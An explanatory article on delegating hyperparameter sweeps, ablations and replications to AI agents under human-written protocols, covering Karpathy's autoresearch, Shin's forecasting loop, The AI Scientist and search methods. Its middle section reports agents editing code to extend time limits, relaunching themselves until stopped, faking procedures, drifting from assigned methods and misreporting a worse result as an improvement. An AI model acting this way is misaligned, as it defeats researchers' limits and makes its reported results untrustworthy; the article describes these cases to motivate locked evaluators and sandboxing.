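# Delegating hyperparameter sweeps, ablations and replications to AI under protocols fixed by humans

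## What the human fixes and what the AI does

In machine learning, a researcher can design an experiment and leave an AI system to carry it out. Before the first run, the researcher writes a protocol that fixes the question, the data, the measure, the budget, the changes the AI may make and the rule for drawing the conclusion. The AI is usually an agent, a language model that writes and runs code in a loop and decides its next step from the results. Researchers tend to hand over necessary, repetitive jobs, such as trying out settings, removing parts of a method to see which ones matter, or repeating somebody else's study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September of that year the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher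 a few days.

### A small example

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, had two language-model agents build classifiers that label dashcam clips as collision or no collision. Li split 1,500 clips into 1,200 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. The example here is a much smaller, hypothetical version of that task, with three settings and fifteen runs.

The classifier has many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds it some of the 1,200 training clips, measures how far its labels are from the right ones, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The learning rate sets the size of each shift. If it is too small, the classifier has barely improved when the budget runs out; if it is too large, the weights jump past good values and may never settle. The learning rate is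 a hyperparameter, which means that somebody chooses it before training, unlike the weights, which are set by training. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters and design options.

The result also depends on chance, because the weights start at random values and the clips arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed show how much the result varies by chance.

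Suppose a researcher tries three learning rates with five seeds each and counts how many of the 150 validation clips each trained classifier labels correctly:

| Learning rate | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 117 | 120 | 118 | 121 | 119 | 119 |
| 0.001 | 126 | 122 | 124 | 127 | 121 | 124 |
| 0.01 | 130 | 112 | 119 | 107 | 117 | 117 |

A learning rate of 0.01 produced the best single run, with 130 clips correct, but also the worst mean. A researcher who goes by the best run would pick 0.01, and one who goes by the mean would pick 0.001. Neither would be cheating, so the protocol has to state the selection rule before anyone sees the scores.

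The choice of clips is another source of luck. For a classifier that is right 83% of the time, the standard error of a score on 150 clips is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 150), or about 3 percentage points, between four and five clips. The difference between two classifiers scored on the same clips is usually less noisy, because they share some of that luck. Running more seeds averages out the luck of training but doesn't reduce the error from having so few clips.

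This is why the data are split into three parts. The validation clips are used to choose between configurations, so the winner's validation score is slightly inflated, because it won partly by happening to suit those 150 clips. The test clips play no part in the choice, so they give a fairer score, provided that the researcher uses them only once, at the end. When an agent does the runs, the validation score is its search score, the number it sees and uses to choose its next run. The test clips become a holdout if the researcher keeps them from the agent and uses them only after the search has ended.

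### Sweeps, ablations, reproductions and replications

The fifteen runs above form a sweep, a series of runs that varies hyperparameters to find which setting works best. The search space is the set of configurations the sweep may try.

In an ablation, the researcher removes or replaces one component of a method and measures the result, to find out which part causes the method's gain. Li's agents, for example, often trained with focal loss, a way of scoring errors that gives less weight to easy clips. To test whether it helps in the small example, a researcher would retrain the classifier with an ordinary loss, keep everything else the same, and compare the means. If the mean falls from 124 to 123, focal loss has contributed very little. This result applies only to the system tested, because a component that is useless in one configuration may matter in another, as the online chapter AI Engineer's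 *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* points out.

Reproductions and replications both test whether a finding holds, but some fields treat the two words as synonyms and others give them opposite meanings. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Research* defines replicability slightly more broadly, to include new computational methods. That broader sense suits machine learning, where a replication often means reimplementing a method from its published description. For the dashcam classifier, a reproduction reruns the original program on the original clips and should give almost identical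 scores. A replication uses new code or new clips, so nobody would expect exactly 124 again, and the outcome is a matter of degree.

A sweep produces an artefact, such as a better classifier, and anyone can test whether it is better. An ablation or a replication produces a claim about the world, and a high score is not evidence that the claim is right. A replication is invalid if the agent pushes its result towards the published number.

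### Who controls what

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) puts the division between human and agent into a compact form. The agent has a history *H* of past experiments. From a set *A* of admissible interventions it picks one, *a*, which is a concrete change to a reference program. The run ends in a state *s*, for instance a trained model, and an evaluation function *g* turns that state into a gain over the reference. Since training involves chance, *s* is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on *a*:

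*s* ~ *E*( · | *a* ),  gain = *g*(*s*)

Under a fixed protocol, the human sets *A*, *E* and *g*, and the agent chooses *a*. In the dashcam example, *A* holds the three learning rates, *E* is the training program with its clips and its random choices, and *g* counts how many more validation clips the new classifier gets right than the reference. Unlike a fixed list of runs, an agent uses *H*, so each choice can depend on every score so far. This makes the search efficient but its results harder to interpret.

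In practice, *A* is far larger than three learning rates. The benchmark *FML-bench* (2026) has 18 research tasks, each with a fixed description, a working program to improve, the program's validation results and a list of the files the agent may edit. Once the agent has used up its steps, the surrounding software picks the version with the best validation score and tests it once on held-out data. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes the extreme of full automation, a system that produces the research idea, code, analysis, manuscript and even a peer review.

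| | Ordinary automated tuning | Fixed protocol with an agent | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Human | Human | AI, sometimes within a topic set by a human |
| Data | Human | Human | AI |
| Measure | Human | Human; the agent may not edit the evaluator, the code that scores each run | AI |
| Search space | Human lists the settings and their ranges | Human sets the limits; agent decides what to vary inside them | AI |
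| Code | Human | Agent, in the files it may edit | AI, sometimes starting from a human template |
| Choice of runs | Search algorithm | Agent, within the budget | AI |
| Analysis | Human | Agent between runs; the human's rule decides the conclusion | AI |
| Write-up | Human | Agent drafts, human answers for it | AI |

In real projects, the division between what the human fixes and what the AI does is less clear. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), humans supplied a research brief with the question, the design constraints and the compute budget; a workflow template with explicit prohibitions; and a requirement that every hypothesis either cite a prior result or be labelled as the agent's own extrapolation. But they also intervened during the project. When progress stalled, they amended the brief to favour structural changes over tuning, and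 they later changed the main benchmark. Changing the benchmark changes the measure, so strictly speaking the programme ran under more than one protocol.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. OpenAI used this scheme to classify the output of its own coding agents and found that every kind of activity had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.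 They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model.

It is less clear whether agents could also take over the top row of the table. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers and had them propose small follow-up experiments, five at a time, and rank each set. Separate agents then attempted all 415 proposals, and three language models judged the results, finding 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new. The experiment a model ranked first matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written down first. This evidence is modest, since it rests on seven papers and a panel of AI judges. It is consistent with a risk assessment that Kanke cites, in which the evaluation organisation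 METR found no sign that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### From grid search to agents

The simplest automatic sweep is grid search, which tries every combination of a few values listed for each hyperparameter. With two hyperparameters and three values each, that makes nine runs. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio explained that this wastes effort because often only one or two hyperparameters matter much. If only one of the two does, the nine runs test just three different values of it. Random search draws new values for every run, so nine runs test nine values of whichever hyperparameter matters. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next configuration. Neural architecture search applied similar ideas to the structure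 of the network, and all these methods became known as automated machine learning. As Li notes, they all search a space that a human has defined in advance, and architecture search typically doesn't change the loss function or the training schedule.

Language models loosened that restriction, because they can propose changes as code. In FunSearch (December 2023), Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues paired a language model with a program that ran and scored its proposals, while a human-written skeleton limited what the model could rewrite. The AI Scientist (August 2024) produced whole papers, at first from human-written templates, and Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch later reduced the set-up to an agent that edits a training file and keeps whatever improves the score. Li's dashcam agents could combine six pretrained feature extractors with five ways of processing the sequence of frames,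 three loss functions and various training options, for a total of 108,000 combinations before counting continuous settings such as the learning rate. They also read error messages from crashed runs and repaired the code. Even so, AI Engineer finds that in all these systems, and in much older ones going back to the law-finding program BACON in 1977, the designers made some of the research decisions before the machine started.

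### Why alignment researchers want this

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, have been keen to delegate work to AI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain why in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They have more promising directions than people to pursue them, and working on well-specified problems takes time from the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. An agent can take on a well-specified problem because such a problem has a starting point, a budget and a score.

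The score also makes the work checkable. Wen and colleagues call such problems "outcome-gradable", and their example was training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) takes the same approach. Its agents retrain a model to fix one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and benchmarks chosen beforehand measure whether the fix worked. Starting the agents off with ideas from human researchers did not improve their results. So, at least for well-understood faults, the valuable human contribution seems to be specifying the test. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck to move from having and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

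*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues more broadly that people should be able to judge much of the empirical alignment work an AI does, because it resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. The essay ranks this work as harder to check than tasks where a number simply has to go up, but easier than conceptual research, which humans check mainly by thinking about it.

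Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more cautious in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, on whose results experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. In the early stages of automation, humans set the targets and make most of the important fuzzy judgements, much as in the middle column of the table. The tasks left to the agents look crisp but contain many small fuzzy judgements about details, and these affect whether the experiment is valid. In automated red teaming, for example, where agents probe a model for bad behaviour, somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

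Even the dashcam sweep leaves room for such a judgment call. Suppose the agent concludes that the run with 107 correct clips had a technical fault and leaves it out. The mean for a learning rate of 0.01 rises from 117 to 119.5, and the setting moves from last place to second. The agent has not changed the question, the data or the measure, and it may even be right about the fault. A protocol with no rule for failed runs permits the exclusion, and a reader who sees only the means won't know about it. How far anyone can trust the conclusions of delegated experiments depends on which errors the fixed protocol rules out.

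## How a protocol is written down and enforced

The researcher in the dashcam example could have settled the argument over the 107-clip run by writing one sentence beforehand about what to do with failed runs. A protocol consists partly of sentences like that, which the agent reads, and partly of code that limits what the agent can do. Many recent projects copy the way Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, divides a protocol between the two.

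### The loop in autoresearch

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gave an agent a small language model to train on a single graphics processor and let it improve the training code overnight. Three files matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads the text, builds the tokeniser (the program that splits text into the chunks, or tokens, that the model reads) and contains the evaluation function. Nobody edits it during the search.
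- `train.py` contains the model, the hyperparameters and the training loop, about 630 lines in all. It is the only file the agent may edit.
- `program.md` contains the instructions, in ordinary English. The human works on this file and leaves the code to the agent.

One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The agent reads the instructions, the current training file and the record of earlier attempts.
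2. It edits the training file to try an idea, such as a different learning rate or one layer fewer.
3. It starts a training run, which lasts five minutes.
4. The evaluation function scores the trained model on validation text. If the run crashes, the agent tries a few times to fix it and then gives up on the idea.
5. If the score has improved, the edit stays and becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent restores the previous version with Git, a program that stores every saved version of a file.
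6. The agent logs the result and starts again, without asking a human whether to continue.

The score is validation bits per byte. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The evaluation function adds up these losses and converts the total to bits per byte of text:

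bits per byte = Σ(−ln *p*) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Lower bits per byte is better, and a model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would score 8. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair between models that split text differently. Suppose one model's tokeniser splits 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.8 nats, and another's splits them into 200 tokens with an average loss of 3.5 nats. The second model has a higher loss per token, but both have a total loss of 700 nats and score 1.01 bits per byte.

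Kahn (2026) reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The same changes sped up training of a larger model by 11%. Critics replied that this was automated machine learning under a new name, and Karpathy disagreed. Both sides are partly right, because the agent was free to rewrite the whole architecture but mostly changed hyperparameters, according to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the code.

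### What a five-minute budget rewards

Without a limit on training time, an agent could improve its score by training for longer. Under a fixed limit, a bigger model has to make up for its slower updates. Karpathy says the limit makes runs comparable whatever the agent changes, and that the search finds the best model for that machine in that time. The limit also allows about 100 experiments a night. The drawback he mentions is that people with different hardware can't compare their results.

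Another drawback is that the set-up tests which changes improve validation quality within a five-minute budget, as the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* puts it, and these aren't necessarily the changes that make a better model. This affects what the agent finds. On Karpathy's progress chart, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the first improvement after the baseline halves the batch, the amount of text the model processes between updates, and the label gives the reason as "more steps". A practitioner writing for O'Reilly ran 40 experiments overnight and got the largest gain from the same change, in the fourth experiment. The New Guard, a small website, ran 127 experiments on a laptop and found that only making the model faster helped.

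Halving the batch size roughly halves the time per update, so about twice as many updates fit into five minutes. Each update also uses a noisier estimate of the right direction, which is usually good enough early in training but may eventually hold the model back in a run that lasts for days. Suppose design A scores 1.00 after five minutes and 0.95 after an hour, while design B scores 1.02 and then 0.90, where lower is better. The loop discards B after five minutes, even though B would have been the better design after an hour.

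The 11% speed-up on a larger model is evidence that Karpathy's changes weren't all artefacts of short runs. But it is the combined effect of 20 changes, so some may have contributed nothing or done harm. The larger model was also still fairly small.

A protocol can fix the number of updates instead. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), a project on radio networks, every run had 2,000 updates and took one or two minutes. Fixing the updates removes the advantage of speed, but it lets a large, slow model use more computation than its rivals. Every budget favors some candidates, so the researcher has to choose one that resembles the intended use, or rerun the best few candidates for longer. Karpathy's plan for large laboratories is to have agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas at increasingly large scales.

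### Rules in code and rules in words

In autoresearch, the 300-second limit on a run is set in a file that the agent must not touch. But the line that checks whether a run has reached this limit is in the training file, which the agent may edit. The training file also calls the evaluation function and prints the score. So an agent could delete the time check or print an invented score, and the *karpathy/autoresearch* notes point out that nothing in the code would stop it. Karpathy also suggests disabling all permissions when starting the agent. The notes conclude that written instructions were enough, at least for this set-up with Claude.

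*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper-writing system of the same name that Sakana AI built with university partners. It reports that when experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the incident and reproduces the edit. In another run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a human stepped in. In a third, it saved a copy of the model after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

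The system could have done these things without intending to deceive anyone. Its job was to change code until an experiment worked, and it could also change the time limit. Lu and colleagues had barely isolated the system from the machine it ran on, and they recommended that other users isolate it strictly.

Later projects set limits that the agent could not change. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that run studies with human participants and can set their own timeouts, up to a hard limit. *CodeScientist* (2025) runs each experiment in a container (a sealed-off software environment) that stops it after 7,200 seconds.

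Scores need the same protection. At every iteration, the radio-network project checks a hash of the evaluator, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an evaluator outside the editable code measures every run, so an agent gains nothing by printing a false score or running time. *Athanor* (2026) separates the roles further. Agents submit requests, and independent services train the models, evaluate them, remove test material from the training data and keep the record.

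| Rule | Weak form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Edit only the training file | The instructions name the file | Software checks the other files' hashes before each run |
| Stop after five minutes | The editable script checks the clock | A separate process ends the run |
| Report the true score | The editable script prints it | An outside evaluator calculates it |
| Don't use the holdout | The instructions forbid it | The data are not on the machine, and the agent has no internet access |
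| Study this method and no other | The instructions forbid alternatives | None; somebody has to read the code |

A hash check also catches changes that the agent didn't make. In the O'Reilly practitioner's overnight run, a linter, a program that tidies code automatically, reset one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The agent looked at the version stored in Git, where the value was still 0.5, and kept proposing experiments. The scores were plausible and nothing crashed. The practitioner used about four hours of computing before discovering the fault. The log was complete, but it recorded settings that the runs hadn't used. To prevent this, the software has to check the file that will run, immediately before running it.

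The last row of the table is harder to fix, because a container that can stop a slow experiment has no way to detect a fake one. In *CodeScientist*, the agent is instructed to run the experiment faithfully, to cut the amount of data before changing the method, and never to fake a procedure that it doesn't know how to implement. The instructions also include a note that the model often does fake procedures.

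### Shin's four files

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested such a protocol on a real research question. Shin adapted Karpathy's design to forecasting and added a holdout.

The problem was how to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one. A simple average is hard to beat. In 2019 Francis Diebold and Shin had proposed a method called peLASSO, which drops some of the forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. Two settings control how strongly it does each. They chose these settings with hindsight and left open how a forecaster could choose them in real time, so Shin asked the agent to find a rule for doing so.

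The protocol has four files: written instructions *C*, an evaluator *S* that the agent may not edit, an editable script *τ*, and a log *L*. Shin's Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

1. The evaluator scores the initial script *τ*₀, here the simple average, on the search sample *D*ˢ. This script is the best so far.
2. For each experiment *k* from 1 to the budget *K*, the agent reads the log and proposes a new script *τ*ₖ.
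3. The evaluator runs it and returns a score *s*ₖ, or the run crashes.
4. If the score has improved, *τ*ₖ becomes the best script. Otherwise the agent goes back to the previous best.
5. Either way, the log gains an entry with the number, the script, the score and the outcome: keep, discard or crash.

The search therefore returns

*τ̂* = arg min *S*(*τ*; *D*ˢ), over *τ* in {*τ*₀, *τ*₁, …, *τ*ₖ}, with *k* = *K*

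This is the best script that one search tried, and the rules may allow a much better one. Shin told the agent in the detailed instructions to log each result before keeping or reverting the change, so that an interruption couldn't erase the record of a failed attempt.

The score was the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared forecast error, over 65 quarters from late 2000 to the end of 2016. The simple average scored 1.504, and peLASSO with hindsight scored 1.400. For each forecast, the evaluator passed only earlier data to the script, so code enforced the rule against looking ahead. Other rules, such as editing only one file, could be checked only afterwards, from the records. The budget was about 200 experiments per search, but a session could exceed it once started.

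Shin ran three separate searches with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, totaling 661 experiments. The agents kept 149 changes and discarded 504, and eight runs crashed. Shin assembled the holdout, 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the searches were finished, then scored the final scripts on it. The table gives each error relative to that of the simple average on the same data, so a number below 1 means a smaller error than the average's.

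| Method | Search sample | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of up to six best forecasters, from the 2019 paper | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Search 1 (232 experiments) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 (228 experiments) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3 (201 experiments) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three searches beat the average on the data they had used. The best of about 200 scores is always partly luck, and every advantage shrank on the holdout. Search 2 went from 49% better than the average to 19% better, and search 3 went from 19% better to 9% worse. Between searches 1 and 3, the one with the better search score did worse on the holdout.

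The log also shows that the agents drifted from the original question. The instructions included the sentence "Do not try to combine with other methods", but also advice to combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical when out of ideas. All three searches began with ways of tuning peLASSO and moved away when progress slowed. Search 1 ended up weighting forecasters by their recent accuracy. Search 2 abandoned peLASSO and instead ranked the forecasters, took the median of the best ones and corrected the result for most of its latest error. Search 3 stayed closest to peLASSO, but at experiment 138 it kept a blend with another method.

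Shin calls a rule machine-checkable if software can detect a violation without judgement. The rule against combining methods isn't machine-checkable, because any working forecasting script gets a score, even one that combines methods. Shin uses "drift" to mean a search that obeys every machine-checkable rule but leaves the set of methods the researcher had in mind. The log makes drift visible, but nothing in the protocol prevents it.

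The holdout doesn't detect drift either. Search 2 drifted furthest from the assignment and did best on the holdout, while search 3 stayed closest and did worst. The first two scripts may well be useful for forecasting, but they don't answer the question of how to tune peLASSO. Shin's appendix answers it better because it also reports intermediate versions. One from search 1 kept the original method and chose its settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a method to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Its relative error was 0.964 on the search sample and 1.027 on the holdout. Two simpler versions from search 3, without the blend, scored 1.005 and 1.020 on the holdout. So the versions that stayed close to the assignment did no better than the simple average on new data, which the headline results don't show.

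Even the good holdout results are weak evidence. Thirty-six quarters is a small sample, and forecast errors in neighbouring quarters tend to be similar, so the test has little statistical power. The one-sided p-values for beating the simple average were 0.177, 0.127 and 0.852, none significant by the usual standard. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from current sources, the results of searches 1 and 2 hardly changed, but that of search 3 went from 1.089 to 0.962, from worse than the average to better.

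Shin kept the later data out of the working folder, but the language model's training text may also have covered the holdout period. If so, the agent might have favored methods that suit the pandemic and the recovery. Leaving out 2020 doesn't change the order of the three searches, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't test for the problem in other years. Shin calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof.

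Finally, the protocol doesn't make ordinary statistical inference valid after a search. A standard p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the method without looking at the results, and logging 200 attempts doesn't correct for them. Shin gives the example of a wage regression in which the agent tries different control variables. If the agent were scored on the p-value of the schooling coefficient, the loop would be automated p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant), even with every attempt logged.

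### The AI Scientist with and without templates

Shin's agents could change how a forecast was made but not how it was scored. The 2024 version of The AI Scientist was much less restricted, because it could rewrite the experiment code, including the measures. It started from a template, a small human-written program that trained a standard model as a baseline, along with a plotting script and the skeleton of a paper. The template also supplied the data and a first set of measures. Lu and colleagues tested three templates, on generating two-dimensional shapes, on small language models and on grokking, a sudden late improvement in a network's performance on new examples.

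Several faults followed. After changing a measure, such as the loss function, the system sometimes compared its result under the new measure with the baseline's result under the old one. Some of its language-model ideas let information from later tokens leak into the prediction, which made the error misleadingly low. One of its papers described an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement. A locked evaluator would have prevented the mismatched comparisons but not the leaks, because a model that sees later tokens gets a low error even when the evaluator is correct. A protocol also needs a rule for drawing conclusions from results to prevent errors like the false claim of improvement.

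Templates also can't guarantee that the code tests the intended idea. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that when independent researchers tried the system, coding errors stopped five of its twelve ideas from running. One experiment that did run was supposed to compare the values 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a setting, but the code kept it at 2. Today's agents make fewer such mistakes, but a locked evaluator still wouldn't detect this one.

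*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) no longer uses templates. The system writes its experiments from scratch and, where it can, uses public datasets with their existing training, validation and test splits. Instead of supplying a starting program, humans fixed the order of work: build a prototype, tune its hyperparameters, run the main experiments, then run ablations. The tuning stage ends when the training curves have settled and the code has run on at least two datasets, and the last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. After each stage, a language model picks the best attempt to carry forward, and the system repeats that attempt with new seeds to compute a mean and standard deviation.

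The second version is stricter about procedure because it builds repeated seeds and ablations into the workflow, although prescribed workflows can also slow agents down. It is looser about everything else, and lets the model choose the measures and judge which attempt is best, partly from how the training curves and plots look. In the notation used earlier, the agent now supplies the evaluation function *g* as well as the intervention *a*.

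Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the template-free version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average reviewer score of 6.33, enough for acceptance. Yamada and colleagues also examined that paper themselves and found inaccurate captions and a possible overlap between datasets, which can inflate a test score. With a template, a human could have checked the data once for all the experiments that used them, whereas now somebody has to check each new paper. This doesn't prove that templates lead to better research, because the two versions also searched in different ways.

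### Predictions recorded before a run

Even with a locked evaluator and a complete log, an agent can try a change for one reason, see the score rise and then write down a different reason. A protocol can limit this by requiring the agent to record a prediction before each run.

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) use software to enforce a protocol on an agent that develops spacecraft controllers. The controllers are neural networks that learn to imitate an optimal solution, and the agent adjusts up to twelve settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. To propose an experiment, the agent must fill in a form with its hypothesis, the settings to change, the part of the search space they belong to, the mechanism it expects, a comparison with the best result so far, and a numerical criterion for what would count against the hypothesis. The software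 rejects any configuration the agent has already tried and any setting it isn't allowed to adjust. One log records successful runs and another records everything, including invalid proposals.

It is also difficult for the agent to give up early. It can stop if it has reached the target, or if it has completed at least six experiments and explored at least four parts of the search space. The software rejects any claim of success if the target hasn't been met.

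In the dashcam example, such an entry might read: "Focal loss will raise the five-seed mean from 124 to at least 127, because the classifier will learn more from the difficult clips. A mean below 125 counts against this." If the mean is 124.5, the agent can't call it encouraging without contradicting its own entry. The radio-network agent works similarly, with one hypothesis per run and an observation, stated in advance, that would disprove it.

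Jain and Linares's software, not the prediction, determines whether a result counts. It compares each run's score with the previous best and with the variation between seeds. It accepts a final configuration only if the mean over fresh seeds beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations and every run meets the safety requirements. In the first of two problems, steering a spacecraft to a target, the baseline missed by 4.04 metres on average. The configuration accepted after 57 experiments missed by an average of 0.10 metres over ten fresh seeds, a gain of about 15 standard deviations. This is strong evidence that the controller improved, but it doesn't show that the predictions helped, because Jain and Linares compared their agent with random search and not with an agent that made no predictions.

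A recorded prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Suppose an agent in autoresearch halves the batch size and predicts a better score because noisier updates will help the model escape poor solutions. The score improves, but only because more updates fit into five minutes. To separate the two explanations, the agent would have to predict what happens when both batch sizes get the same number of updates, and then run that experiment.

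## How an AI searches for good settings

A protocol can require an agent to write down its prediction, but the agent still has to choose which experiment to run. In the notation used earlier, a search method is a rule that takes the history *H* and returns the next change *a*. A programmer can write the rule for the older methods in a few lines. An agent instead uses a language model to read the record and propose the next change, which makes the rule more flexible but harder to analyse.

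### Grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation

Grid search tries every combination on its list in a fixed order, regardless of the scores. With *k* values for each of *d* hyperparameters, the list has *k*^*d* entries. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training file of Karpathy's autoresearch. A grid with three values for each would take about 4.8 million runs, or 45 years at five minutes a run.

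Random search draws every value from a distribution that the researcher sets, and it too ignores the scores of earlier runs. Learning rates usually need a logarithmic scale, because drawing them evenly between 0.0001 and 0.01 would put about 91% of the draws above 0.001. The chance that *n* random runs include at least one of the best 5% of configurations is 1 − 0.95^*n*, so 59 runs give a 95% chance, however many hyperparameters there are. In a large space, though, the best 5% may include many mediocre configurations.

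Bayesian optimisation does use the scores, by fitting a statistical model to them called a surrogate. As Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Discovery Models*, an acquisition function combines the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty for a configuration into one number, the value of trying it. The method runs the configuration with the highest value, refits the surrogate and repeats.

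A common acquisition function is expected improvement. If the surrogate predicts a score with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the best score so far is *f*\*, then

EI = (*μ* − *f*\*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*),  *z* = (*μ* − *f*\*) / *σ*

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. In the dashcam example, the best mean was 124 correct clips, at a learning rate of 0.001. Suppose the surrogate predicts 124.5 ± 0.5 for a learning rate of 0.0008, close to a tested value, and 123 ± 4 for 0.003, in the gap between two tested values. The expected improvements are 0.54 and 1.15 clips. The method therefore tries 0.003, even though its predicted score is lower, because a large gain is possible there.

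The comparisons below include two related methods. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides past runs into good and bad, then looks for configurations that resemble the good runs much more than the bad ones. CMA-ES samples configurations from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored well.

### What a language-model agent adds

These methods treat a crashed run as just a bad score, whereas an agent can try to repair the run. In Li's dashcam project, the first patch worked in 52 of 64 cases. Typical patches reduced the batch size after a graphics processor ran out of memory, or supplied a missing file.

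An agent also begins with knowledge from its training. In one of Ferreira and colleagues' searches, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences and a compute-heavy form of attention that reaches far back in the text. A language model changed the batch to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware, chose a short-range form of attention that needs less compute, and raised a learning rate. The run set a new best score, but nobody can tell from it which of the changes helped.

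The agent can also add options outside the original design space. Li's agents proposed feeding the classifier features from three pretrained extractors at once. They tried over 50 versions, and the best ranked tenth in the whole project.

Language models have been worse at keeping track of numbers. Ferreira and colleagues tested two methods that use a language model as the surrogate. Both could see the history of earlier runs, but 48% and 61% of their runs ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE. An agent restricted to the 14 hyperparameters instead made such small changes that its score improved only from about 0.991 to 0.990 bits per byte in 24 hours. All three methods used a mid-sized open model with its reasoning mode turned off, so stronger models may not fail in the same way.

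### The 10,469 dashcam experiments

Li's March 2026 study is the largest record of such a search. For 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared a leaderboard. In each cycle, an agent read the top 20 configurations, a summary of recent choices and the latest failures, then proposed three to five new configurations. Ordinary software expanded the promising ones into small sweeps. The project generated 42,042 candidates and completed 10,469 of them. It used 3,227 hours of GPU time and cost about $2,000 in language-model fees.

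The score was average precision, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every collision above every harmless clip and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. The best configuration scored 0.9245. It combined V-JEPA 2, a feature extractor pretrained on video, with Zipformer, a network originally designed for speech recognition. The agents had spent the first ten days on extractors made for still images.

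Li wanted to know whether the agents had really searched for architectures or had just tuned hyperparameters. To find out, Li grouped the runs by architecture, meaning the combination of extractor and frame-processing network, and calculated

*η*² = variation between the group means / total variation

Architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and everything else, described as hyperparameters, accounted for 6%. These figures come from 838 runs in 12 groups of very unequal size. When Li took ten runs from each of 11 groups, architecture's share fell to 50%. Among runs that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of frame-processing network explained only 3.5%. Most of the "architecture" effect therefore comes from the choice of a pretrained extractor.

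The percentage also depends on which bad options the agents tried. Suppose half the runs use an extractor that averages 0.55 and half use one that averages 0.90, while tuning spreads the scores around each average with a standard deviation of 0.03. The choice of extractor then explains 97% of the variance in scores. If the agents had never tried the bad extractor, the choice of extractor would explain none of it, although tuning would matter as much as before. So Li's 94% shows that some extractors were far better than others for this task, but it doesn't measure how well the agents searched.

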